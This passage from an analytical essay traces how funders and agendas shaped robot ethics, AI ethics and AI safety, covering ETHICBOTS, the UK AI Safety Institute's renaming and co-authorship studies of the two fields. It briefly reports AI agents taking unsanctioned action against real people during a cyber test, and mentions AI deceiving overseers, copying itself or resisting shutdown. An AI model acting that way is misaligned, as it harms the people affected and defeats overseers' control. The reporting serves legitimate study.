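If the roadmap influenced any European grant, it was most likely the one for ETHICBOTS, the project that participants heard about in Genoa. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists ten organisations in the project, led by the University of Naples Federico II. They include Scuola di Robotica, Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna and CNRS, the French research organisation that LAAS belongs to. The groups behind the EURON workshop therefore all took part in ETHICBOTS too.

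The money came first, however. The Commission opened its call for research into ethics on 26 May 2004, almost two years before the Genoa workshop, with a budget of €5.4 million. The identifier that the European Commission (2004) gave this call also appears in ETHICBOTS's official record. CORDIS's *Call for proposals* lists the areas open to applicants:

- responsible research and use of science and technology
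- networks, dialogue, awareness-raising and training in ethics
- emerging ethical issues and their international dimension

The Commission soon reissued the call without the area of responsible research and extended the deadline to 15 October 2004. According to CORDIS's *Commission re-publishes research into ethics call for proposals*, applicants could ask for a targeted research project, a support action or a coordination action, which pays for researchers to meet and plan together. Neither notice mentions robots. A proposal about conscious machines could have fitted "emerging issues" as easily as one about care robots, so the applicants probably narrowed the scope themselves when they chose their subject.

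The Commission funded ETHICBOTS as a coordination action under "emerging issues". Its members studied how people combine with three kinds of technology: software agents, robots that share human surroundings, and devices inside the body. The CORDIS summary of their aims lists human identity, discrimination, responsibility for warfare, emotional bonds with machines, and the "autonomy and accountability" of artificial systems. These aims are wider than those of the roadmap, which covered only robots, but they do not include machine consciousness, robot rights or loss of control over very capable machines.

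The project's researchers chose their case studies by asking how imminent a technology was, how novel it was, and how far it would spread through society. The imminence criterion has much the same effect as the roadmap's ten-year window, since it would exclude a robot with feelings however novel it was. Some of the same organisations worked on both projects, so the resemblance does not show that one copied the other.

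The size of the grant is not public. CORDIS lists no figure for the European contribution, so the €5.4 million for the whole call sets only an upper limit on it.

The philosopher Rafael Capurro, who took part in ETHICBOTS, shared the preference for nearer problems. *The Quest for Roboethics* (Capurro, 2011) described the questions raised by people's dealings with robots as "theoretically less ambitious but practically more important" than the possibility of moral machines. Yet Capurro's contribution to ETHICBOTS examined what robots imply for theories of knowledge, being and the mind. Evidently, a philosopher in a funded project could study more than practical problems.

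### What later European projects had to deliver

ETICA, which ran from 2009 to 2011, covered 11 emerging technologies, including AI, robotics and affective computing (software that detects or simulates emotion). CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* explains that the project's members identified the ethical issues each technology might raise, studied how governments and institutions handled them, and wrote policy recommendations. Another project, RoboLaw, looked at what laws and regulations robots would need. CORDIS's *The laws and ethics of robotics* traces that question to European legal scholars of the 1980s, long before anyone used the word "roboethics".

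A later project, SIENNA, reviewed the ethics of AI and robotics and compared academic and media debates in 12 countries. Its researchers also wrote a history of the academic debate and described the institutions that supported it.

Funders can narrow a subject through the results they ask for, without explicitly excluding any topic. In one later ethics call on CORDIS, applicants had to produce operational guidelines for research ethics committees and propose a code of conduct for researchers in each of three fields. They also had to involve civil society organisations and panels of citizens. A philosopher studying whether a machine could suffer would have struggled to promise an operational guideline. The Commission hoped the results would also apply to other new technologies, so it did not design this requirement around robots. An early robotics roadmap is therefore an unlikely source for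 it.

### Funders who wrote their own agendas

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 research priorities are the best example of an agenda that funding followed closely. Within days of their release that January, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In July the institute announced 37 grants worth about $7 million, chosen from nearly 300 applications. It had asked for work on making AI robust and beneficial, as distinct from making it more capable.

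This order of events does not prove that the agenda attracted the money. Musk had already warned publicly about AI and had attended the conference where researchers discussed the priorities. The conference, the agenda and the donation all came out of the same concern. The agenda did affect how the institute divided the money, because the people who promoted it also ran the competition. They interpreted it broadly enough to include Peter Asaro and Wendell Wallach, who worked on the law and ethics of robots.

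The US National Science Foundation (NSF) included scope statements in its calls for proposals. In 2019 it began a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon, and each planned to contribute up to $10 million over three years. Amazon had no role in selecting the projects. In 2023 the NSF opened a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, with money from the philanthropies Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on ordinary tasks. A project to make a speech recogniser more accurate for everyone would therefore have been ineligible, though one to make it detect its own failures might have qualified.

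The AAAI panel advised researchers to concentrate on shorter-term challenges, but a donor who disagreed could ignore that advice. Seven years later, in 2016, Open Philanthropy made risks from advanced AI a major priority. It gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million in 2019 to start a centre for security and emerging technology at Georgetown University.

| Funding | Who set the scope | When |
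|---|---|---|
| European ethics call, 2004 | The Commission in broad terms, then the applicants | Before the grants and before the EURON roadmap |
| Future of Life Institute grants, 2015 | The institute and the researchers it had brought together | Days before the donation |
| US programme on fairness, 2019 | The NSF, with Amazon as co-funder | With the money |
| US programme on safe learning, 2023 | The NSF, with philanthropic co-funders | With the money |

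Research on machine consciousness received some public money even though the ethics agendas left it out. In 2004 the EPSRC, the British research council, gave nearly £500,000 to a project led by Owen Holland at the University of Essex. Holland wanted to investigate consciousness by building a robot with an internal model of itself and its surroundings. In 2021, two years after the European Commission's expert group reduced artificial consciousness to a footnote, the European Innovation Council opened a funding call, "Awareness Inside", for research on awareness in artificial systems. The officials who ran that budget evidently did not feel bound by the ethics guidelines.

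Research on the welfare of AI systems has depended more on private donors. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy and its partners offered fellowships and grants for research on whether digital systems could be sentient. They chose the subject because they thought others had neglected it, which suggests that neglect can attract funders who look for gaps even if it deters others.

### What the UK's AI Safety Institute promised

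The clearest before-and-after case is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which already had staff, money and a published agenda when ministers excluded a subject from its work. The government set it up in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore all the risks of new models, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control.

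In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), officials set out four areas for early testing:

- *Dual-use capabilities*, such as help with cybercrime or with weapons.
- *Societal impacts*, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, manipulation and harm to privacy.
- *System safety and security*, meaning how well safeguards resist attack.
- *Loss of control*, including an AI system's ability to deceive its overseers or copy itself.

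They expected this list to grow with the institute. They also suggested that its researchers might develop ways to check training data for bias.

The institute did start work on bias. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) published an experiment on career advice. Its researchers wanted to study a bias that could cost somebody money, so they proceeded in three steps:

1. They wrote profiles of teenagers with various school interests, hobbies and personalities.
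2. They varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood for social class.
3. They had a language model act as the teenager's friend and recommend a career.

For one teenager interested in French and history, the model suggested diplomacy in 93% of its answers and a career as a historian in 4% if the parents were affluent. If they were less affluent, it suggested diplomacy in 13% and a career as a historian in 74%.

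The institute's researchers also repeated an earlier study of stereotypes in image generators, with newer and more varied models. The pictures were better but still stereotyped. When asked for a picture of a poor white person, some models still mostly produced people who were not white.

The researchers' attention was already moving elsewhere. They planned to build on the bias work by studying more realistic conversations, with a particular focus on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs.

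### A new name and a narrower remit

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, to study criminal misuse.

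Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the minister said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ten days after the announcement, the UK government (2025) said in a letter to a parliamentary committee that others were already dealing with bias and freedom of speech.

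This history is hard to reconcile with the government's 2023 documents, which listed bias as a subject of the institute's early work. The change of government in July 2024 may explain the difference, since Kyle had not written the original remit.

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, was alarmed by the exclusion. In 2023 the government had said the new institute would build on work on societal impacts by organisations including the Ada Lovelace Institute. The fact-checking charity Full Fact also objected, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

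### Research, grants and jobs before and after

In *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025), the renamed AI Security Institute said its leaders chose research areas by considering whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI made it worse, and whether a government body was best placed to find solutions. The six areas they chose were cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

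Biased career advice could be widespread, but it is difficult to present as a threat to national security. It might have come under societal resilience, which covers the effects of AI on economic and social structures. The AI Security Institute set up a team under that heading whose concerns include chatbots that influence young people towards self-harm, AI tools that undermine learning in schools, and failures in financial services. Research on social harms therefore continued despite the ministers' exclusion of bias.

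The AI Security Institute's public list of blog posts about its research and organisation has 25 posts from February 2024 up to the renaming and 72 from then until the end of October 2026.

| Posts on the institute's blog | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 25 | 72 |
| Bias or discrimination in the title or summary | 0 | 0 |
| Mainly about criminal misuse | 0 | 3 |
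| Labelled "Human Influence" | 1 | 4 |

These figures are rough, because the list leaves out some papers and a summary can omit part of a post. The career advice experiment, for example, is missing from the count because it appeared inside a longer post on methods. But if bias had remained a major subject after February 2024, at least one post in the following year would probably have featured it. The institute seems to have moved away from bias while its official scope still included it.

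That makes it more believable when Kyle promises that the work would not change, although the claim that the priorities had always been the same is still wrong. Researchers had started work on bias, published results and then largely turned to other topics. The 2025 statement mostly recorded that shift. It also made the shift harder to reverse, because anyone at the institute who wanted to return to bias would have to contradict ministers' public commitment.

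The new subject, criminal misuse, left clearer traces than the excluded one. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* advertised jobs in its criminal misuse team. UKTN reported in July 2025 that these included a head for this work and a research engineer. In 2024, by contrast, the institute had described a societal impacts team of engineers, behavioural scientists and social scientists, led by the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield. After the renaming, the institute still employed social scientists, who studied persuasion, political information and models' tendency to flatter users.

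The institute's grants changed more gradually. In October 2024 it invited researchers from universities, companies and civil society to apply for up to £200,000 each to study "systemic AI safety", which deals with AI's effects on the wider systems it enters. It announced 20 awards in April 2025, two months after the renaming, so the programme continued after the change of remit. The trade association techUK (2025) reported that the institute had meanwhile opened a Challenge Fund for research on preventing the misuse of AI.

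By February 2026 the AI Security Institute and its partners had raised £27 million for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and had chosen 60 projects. The research questions the institute published in 2026 included alignment, control and autonomy, although its renaming announcement had not mentioned loss of control. The announcement was therefore a better guide to what the institute would exclude than to what it would fund.

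Events also influenced the agenda, making loss of control urgent without a minister having to revise the institute's scope. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. It then changed its security and investigated why one of the models had behaved this way.

### Why a roadmap has less power

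The British case shows that ministers who control an institute's budget can exclude a subject in one sentence, expect staff to comply, and create a team for a different subject at the same time. The researchers are employees, so someone who wants to spend the year working on career advice may have to find another job.

EURON paid for the roadmap contributors' workshop, but the contributors did not decide who received research grants afterwards. A roboticist who disagreed with the scope statement could carry on as before, and a philosopher hardly needed a grant. Even the British ministers could exclude bias only from their own institute. Other programmes, such as Responsible AI UK, still supported research on AI and society, and the government used this division of labour to defend its decision.

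A roadmap without a budget might still affect spending through technical standards. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, placed the EURON roadmap and the British principles at the start of a path from ethics to standards and then to regulation. They acknowledged that this simplified a process with many other influences. Most standards are voluntary, but a government can require its suppliers to meet one, which can affect a whole supply chain without any new law.

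Such a requirement would mainly affect what manufacturers spend on their products. A company that wants to sell care robots to hospitals has to show that they are safe, and may pay for research to prove it. It has no similar reason to investigate whether the robots could have experiences, unless a standard includes that question. A standard that took its list of problems from the roadmap could have the same omissions without including the sentence that explained them.

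## Did the exclusions divide AI ethics from AI safety?

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly write papers with people from their own field and seldom discuss the other field's ideas. The early robotics agendas probably did little to cause this divide. The two communities grew out of different problems, with different donors and methods, and recent accounts of their origins don't mention roboethics.

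### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the division through co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, and sorted them in four steps:

1. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias".
2. A language model read the titles and abstracts and removed papers whose main subject was neither field. This left 6,442.
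3. They divided each paper's safety matches by all its matches. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed.
4. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers.

Their main result concerns homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Suppose three safety researchers have all written papers with one another, three ethics researchers have done the same, and one safety researcher has written a paper with one ethics researcher. Six of the seven links are within a group, so homophily is 86%. Random partnerships would give about 40%, because six of the 15 possible pairs are within a group. For each group alone, homophily is 75%, because three of the four links involving its members are within the group.

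In the real network, which covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These three figures fit together exactly if the network has only two groups. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have left mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned each of them to one side, although 51% of the authors were mixed. That share probably overstates how many people work in both fields, since one stray keyword is enough to classify an author as mixed. But it still means that the 83.1% describes a simplified network.

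Roytburg and Miller also found that a few researchers provide most of the connections between the fields, but the same would be true of almost any two groups in the network. According to the abstract, 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of these connections. The detailed results are about authors, and the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, because a few prolific people connect the whole network.

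Safety and ethics researchers were also modestly separated in the co-authorship network. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. At seven links, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field was no longer statistically significant.

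The choice of keywords also matters, because the study counted "explainability" as safety and "transparency" as ethics, though people often use the two words for similar work. The study leaves out preprints, where much safety research first appears, and citations, so it can't show whether the two groups read each other's work. Because it begins in 2020, it also can't show when the division started or whether any earlier document contributed to it.

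AI safety is not a single closed group either. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science PhD students, maps the connections among 1,815 authors from 363 institutions who wrote 200 safety papers between 2015 and 2025. More than 95% of them belonged to one connected network. Universities were more central than the leading AI companies, whose researchers published a lot but mostly with one another. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter of connectors. The paper compares the field to a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power but remain independent.

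They had picked the papers by hand, starting from landmark works and reading lists popular with safety researchers. Readers objected that 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that a single fellowship programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, and suggested that universities might look central because such programmes recruit mentors from them. The map also includes no AI ethics papers, so it shows how varied AI safety is but not how far it is from AI ethics.

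### How often each field discusses the other

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined the contents of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to AI ethics.

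They then had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales: how directly it engaged with the other field, and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They called papers with low scores on both "disengaged", and 95.4% of the papers fell into this group. The other 163 divided as follows:

- 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing their disagreements.
- 59 discussed the disagreements and tried to build something common.
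- 32 rejected the other field's approach.

Few papers in either field rejected the other. The share was 1.5% among ethics papers and less than a quarter of that among safety papers.

"Disengaged" suggests a refusal to talk, which the evidence doesn't show. A paper that proves a theorem about robust learning would score low on both scales even if its authors admired AI ethics. Most specialised papers say little about neighbouring fields, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not compare these two fields with another pair. The people who checked the scores reached substantial agreement only after they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgments. The figures are good evidence that discussion between the two fields is rare, but weaker evidence that it is rarer than between other fields.

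### "Presentists" and "futurists"

People in the debate described two camps well before anyone counted papers. In October 2016, the month of the White House report, Baum (2016) described one group of experts who wanted action against superintelligent computers, even if these were centuries away, and another who thought fear of them was premature. Baum thought some actions would help with both kinds of problem.

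*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) called the groups "futurists" and "presentists" and urged them to reconcile. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) described two "seemingly separate communities" and said it was a mistake to see their problems as disconnected.

These accounts explained the division by time, with some people worried about current AI and others about future AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that this was too simple, because writers were using "near-term" and "long-term" for four different contrasts.

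| Contrast | What people call near-term | What people call long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Problems with current AI systems | Problems with much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects far in the future |
| Certainty | Problems that researchers understand fairly well | Uncertain or speculative problems |
| Extremity | Harm on any scale | Harm on a very large scale |

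The four don't always go together. An algorithm that unfairly refuses loans is a current system, and researchers understand the problem reasonably well. But if many lenders used it for decades, it could make inequality very hard to reverse, which would be a long-term impact. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such questions because neither camp considered them its own.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also showed how the idea of two camps could confuse a debate. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who sat on both the AAAI and Stanford panels, cited a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was not coming soon and so was not a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's argument for the threat did not depend on superhuman AI coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone concluded that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and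 feasible it was to work on the problem now. The same confusion between an improbable danger and a distant one made the early American reports hard to interpret.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, called the communities "fuzzy" and looked for beliefs that might separate them, such as whether the effects of today's AI will last or whether a policy made now could still matter after the technology has changed. They argued that harm from current systems could leave society more vulnerable to later dangers, so people worried about the long term have reason to care about the present. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they found that the real disagreements did not divide people neatly into two camps. They proposed that the communities cooperate on measures both supported, even if their reasons differed.

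None of these proposals seems to have changed much, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still found little discussion between the fields in papers published up to July 2025.

### Did AI ethics inherit its scope from roboethics?

The early agendas may have divided AI ethics from AI safety. The EURON roadmap dealt with human conduct, which is also the subject of much of AI ethics, and left out loss of control, which became a central subject of AI safety. Perhaps AI ethics researchers adopted the roadmap's limits, and anyone who wanted to study the problems it excluded had to build another field.

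The timing does not fit the claim that the exclusions divided AI ethics from AI safety. The first institutes for long-run risk were founded before the roadmap, and Baum did not describe the two factions until a full decade after it. During that decade, machine learning moved from laboratories into banks, courts and hospitals.

The roadmap's exclusions also don't match the current division between AI ethics and AI safety. Its contributors gave a good deal of attention to unpredictable robot behavior, which is now a safety subject. They set aside the moral status of machines, which researchers still classify inconsistently. Roytburg and Miller told their language model to count it as AI ethics. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, with Serena Oduro, 2026) put the welfare of AI systems under safety, but found only one paper mainly about it among 2,182 safety papers at ten large conferences. If the exclusions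 had pushed the omitted problems into a field of their own, moral status should have gone there too.

The best evidence that AI ethics and AI safety inherited the early roadmaps' exclusions would be citations of those roadmaps in work by the fields' founders. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 research priorities cite the British principles of robotics but still cover superintelligence.

Silva and Oduro trace AI ethics to studies that documented discrimination in face analysis, health care and web search. The researchers behind these studies started with products already in use, which is enough to explain why they did not write about superintelligence, even without the exclusions in a robotics roadmap.

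Other accounts also leave roboethics out. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Their ethics keywords include "machine ethics" but not "roboethics", and they cite no roboethics document. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both fields to the mid-2010s, with older roots in technology ethics, science and technology studies, and safety engineering.

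Accounts written so much later can omit an influence, especially one that spread through workshop conversations. Still, if an agenda had set the limits of AI ethics, these accounts would probably contain some trace of it.

The best case that later work inherited the early roadmaps' approach comes from robot ethics and regulation, rather than from AI ethics or AI safety. *Integrative Robo-Ethics* (Fleres, Veling and colleagues, 2023) describes all later work on the ethics and regulation of robotics as a reworking of Veruggio's original approach. It traces that approach from the 2006 roadmap to the RoboLaw project's 2014 guidelines, and then to Mady Delvaux's 2016 draft of the European Parliament's resolution on robotics.

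Even Delvaux's draft did not keep to the roadmap's limits. It proposed electronic personhood for some robots, although the roadmap's contributors had declined to examine robot rights. Its code for engineers did draw on principles from bioethics, as the roadmap had, so people could adopt the roadmap's approach to ethics without its scope. Fleres and colleagues also trace the roadmap's influence only to European robot law, not to the conferences where AI ethics and AI safety researchers publish.

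*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a more plausible influence on the boundary between AI ethics and AI safety, because it listed fairness separately from its five safety problems. Roytburg and Miller treat it as the text that turned philosophical worries into technical research. But the two groups already existed when it was published in 2016.

### Different donors, venues and methods

Much of AI safety developed outside universities. Its early institutes relied on private donors, and effective altruists later brought in many more people and much more money. Silva and Oduro draw on research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with common methods, common beliefs about long-term and catastrophic risk, and overlapping sources of funding. Its members created their own vocabulary and canon of texts, and held much of their discussion on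 web forums such as LessWrong.

This independence had drawbacks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Their independence also meant that a graduate student in fairness and a newcomer to AI safety could train for years without sharing a teacher or a funder.

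Separate conferences explain less of the divide between AI ethics and AI safety than we might expect. AI ethics has had two main conferences since 2018, and AI safety has no comparable peer-reviewed one. Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 63 appeared at the three conferences devoted to ethics and society. But about two-thirds of the 4,226 ethics papers appeared at the big machine learning and language conferences, as did nearly all the safety papers. Thousands of researchers from both fields therefore had the chance to meet every year.

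When they did meet, they would have found that they worked in very different ways.

| Share of papers that | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analyse the inside of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

The last row partly reflects the study's definitions, since Silva and Oduro defined AI ethics as research on the harm that AI does to people and groups. The other rows are more informative. Someone who studies a model's internal calculations and someone who interviews people about a welfare algorithm need different training, data and reviewers, so they might have little reason to write a paper together even if they agree completely about which risks matter.

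The study also shows how much any measurement depends on how researchers define the two fields. Roytburg and Miller found about as many pure safety papers as pure ethics papers. Silva and Oduro, using many of the same conferences, found almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers, mainly because they used a narrower definition of safety that left out most work on robustness and explainability.

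### The political quarrel

Some critics believe the division is about power. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* in *Wired* in December 2022, shortly after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, which had funded effective altruist causes. Gebru (2022) called effective altruism overwhelmingly white and male. She argued that its ideology was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to build harmful systems.

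Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later developed this criticism, grouping seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. As Silva and Oduro summarise the argument, these movements inherited early eugenicists' ideas about ranking people by intelligence. They promise a technological utopia and warn of an apocalypse, and the warning encourages believers to build superintelligence before anyone else does.

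The last point identifies a real problem, since several people who feared advanced AI went on to found or fund companies that develop it. The history of the ideas is less useful for judging the risk, because whether a capable machine might resist being switched off does not depend on what the claim's first supporters thought about intelligence tests. Not all safety researchers hold these beliefs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against assuming that they are all committed longtermists, or that AI ethics researchers deny what AI can do.

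Some of the strongest critics of AI safety published in the same special issue as opponents of robot rights, and their objections concerned present politics rather than anything in a 2006 roadmap. The issue, from the journal *First Monday*, included papers by Ahmed and Torres. Its editors argued that wealthy industrialists constrained what researchers could say in mainstream computer science publications. According to an interview published by Tech Policy Press, the issue had articles on the culture of AI safety, the promise of artificial general intelligence, and how to debunk robot rights.

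Gebru's essay appeared six years after Baum first described the two groups, so this quarrel probably deepened the division without starting it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think private funding, lobbying and differences between the communities may be the main causes of open confrontation, but they did not measure these factors.

### Does AI safety distract from present harms?

Critics most often accuse AI safety of diverting attention from people whom AI is already hurting. Money, talent and political attention are limited, and even a small chance of extinction can seem to outweigh any number of unfair loan decisions, so the future problem always comes first. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until somebody has removed a danger that may never arrive. Campaigners made a similar complaint before the Bletchley summit.

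Some prominent people on the other side have said things that support this worry. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once humans were extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called the replacement of humans by digital intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Both men ranked bias below these threats, though neither statement means that nobody should work on it.

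AI safety researchers, for their part, complain that calls for justice or inclusion in AI ethics are often too general for an engineer to act on. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. It criticizes how some ethics research is done and does not show that the harm being studied is unimportant.

AI safety distracted from AI ethics only if it took resources that ethics would otherwise have received. At the conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, but because the conferences grew, the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Safety research therefore did not stop ethics research from growing. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2% in 2025. Safety may have displaced some ethics research there, but the rapid growth of other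 subjects could also explain the drop.

It is even harder to judge whether funding for AI safety reduced funding for AI ethics. A donor who gives because of the risk of extinction might have spent the same money on pandemics or nuclear weapons if AI safety had not existed, in which case AI ethics lost nothing. But when a government department or university has one budget for "responsible AI", each post in one field may well leave one fewer for the other.

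The accusation is most convincing when applied to political attention, because a summit has a limited number of sessions and a minister can promote only a few priorities. Silva and Oduro point to the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish, which set out when a company must add safeguards. Most cover biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but do not say when discrimination would require safeguards. The chipmaker NVIDIA is an exception, since its framework sends cases of large-scale unlawful discrimination to an ethics committee. The framework from Cohere, which develops language models, also covers discriminatory outcomes. These exceptions show that the other companies did not have to choose between the two kinds of harm.

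British ministers excluded bias from their institute's work in favour of crime and national security, not extinction. Work on bias can therefore lose its place on an agenda to topics other than extinction risk, the one its supporters most fear will displace it.

In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, Häggström (2026) argues that the conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings. He traces it to the idea that the two fields compete for a fixed pool of attention and resources. He thinks they should join forces against the "accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster. This could work where both fields want the same thing, such as outside audits of AI companies, but it would not settle how to divide a budget that really is fixed.

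### Problems that belong to both fields

Published research in AI ethics and AI safety overlaps more than the quarrel between the fields suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, misuse, and systems that fail when conditions change. Both also try to learn what people value and build it into AI systems. Safety researchers usually ask whether a system follows the values it has been given, while ethics researchers ask whose values these are.

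Most published safety research is also less concerned with catastrophe than its critics or supporters imply. In Silva and Oduro's sample, 72% of safety papers were about interpretability, deliberate attacks on models, or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling uncooperative AI, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The sample covers only conference papers, so it misses much of the work that laboratories and nonprofits publish themselves. Still, it is evidence against the view that one field studies present systems and the other imaginary ones. According to *Studying People to Study AI*, safety researchers have also broadened their work in response to criticism, paying more attention to governance and to the wider systems in which people use AI.

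In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include fairness research. They find this definition simple and appealing, but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. The division between AI ethics and AI safety therefore depends partly on what people choose to call their work, which a later agenda could change more easily than their training.

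Some problems need expertise in both ethics and safety. Developers filter abusive text or train a model not to produce it, and would normally describe this as making the model safer. Silva and Oduro found several studies in which such measures harmed minority users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers framed and published these studies as ethics, so an engineer who reads only the safety literature could easily miss them.

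A new professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, was set up to bring the two fields together. Roytburg and Miller presented their study at its second conference in 2026. They noted that even this association tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks in its call for papers.

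## Was it reasonable to leave these problems out?

In 2006 it was reasonable to leave machine consciousness and long-run risk out of a first roadmap for robot ethics. Nobody knew how to build a conscious robot, or one that its operators could not stop, and many nearer problems needed attention. The contributors had a weaker case for leaving out robots' moral decisions, since researchers had already written programs that weighed moral duties. Their least defensible choice was to set no date for revisiting these subjects, although a review would have taken very little effort.

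### "Not yet", "not our task" and "not a real problem"

People who exclude a subject from an agenda may be making any of three claims, and each needs a different defence.

| Claim | What its supporters have to show | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet | The problem is distant, and there will be time to prepare for it later | The problem comes sooner, or preparation takes longer |
| Not our task | Other people are working on it and have the means to do so | Nobody is, or those people lack money or access |
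| Not a real problem | The question is confused or rests on a false premise | A good counter-argument |

The organisers of the Bletchley summit left out bias on the grounds that other international efforts were dealing with it, so their defence depended on how good those efforts were. The British group of 2010 came close to denying that there was a problem when it described robots as simply tools. A forecast of when robots might be able to suffer can't support that position. Anyone who answers Prescott's worry about unnoticed suffering by saying that such robots are decades away is instead arguing that the problem can wait, and should give a date for taking it up.

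EURON's contributors said it was too early to address consciousness. They gave "the same reasons" for leaving out robots' moral decisions, although their preference for studying human conduct implied a different reason, that the subject was outside their task. In his later interview, Veruggio came closer to saying that there was no real problem to study. A critic who refutes one of these three reasons may still have to answer the others.

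The AAAI panel's judgment that loss of control was unlikely is harder to classify. It depended on how fast AI was advancing, so it needed regular review, just as a decision to postpone a problem does.

### Nordmann's case against speculative ethics

The fullest argument for leaving distant problems alone came from the debate over nanotechnology. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann criticised ethicists for debating technologies that might one day make people immortal or connect their minds to machines. He developed the paper from a talk in Oxford in March 2006, the month the Genoa workshop ended, so the EURON contributors could not have read it. But it contains much of the argument missing from their short scope statement.

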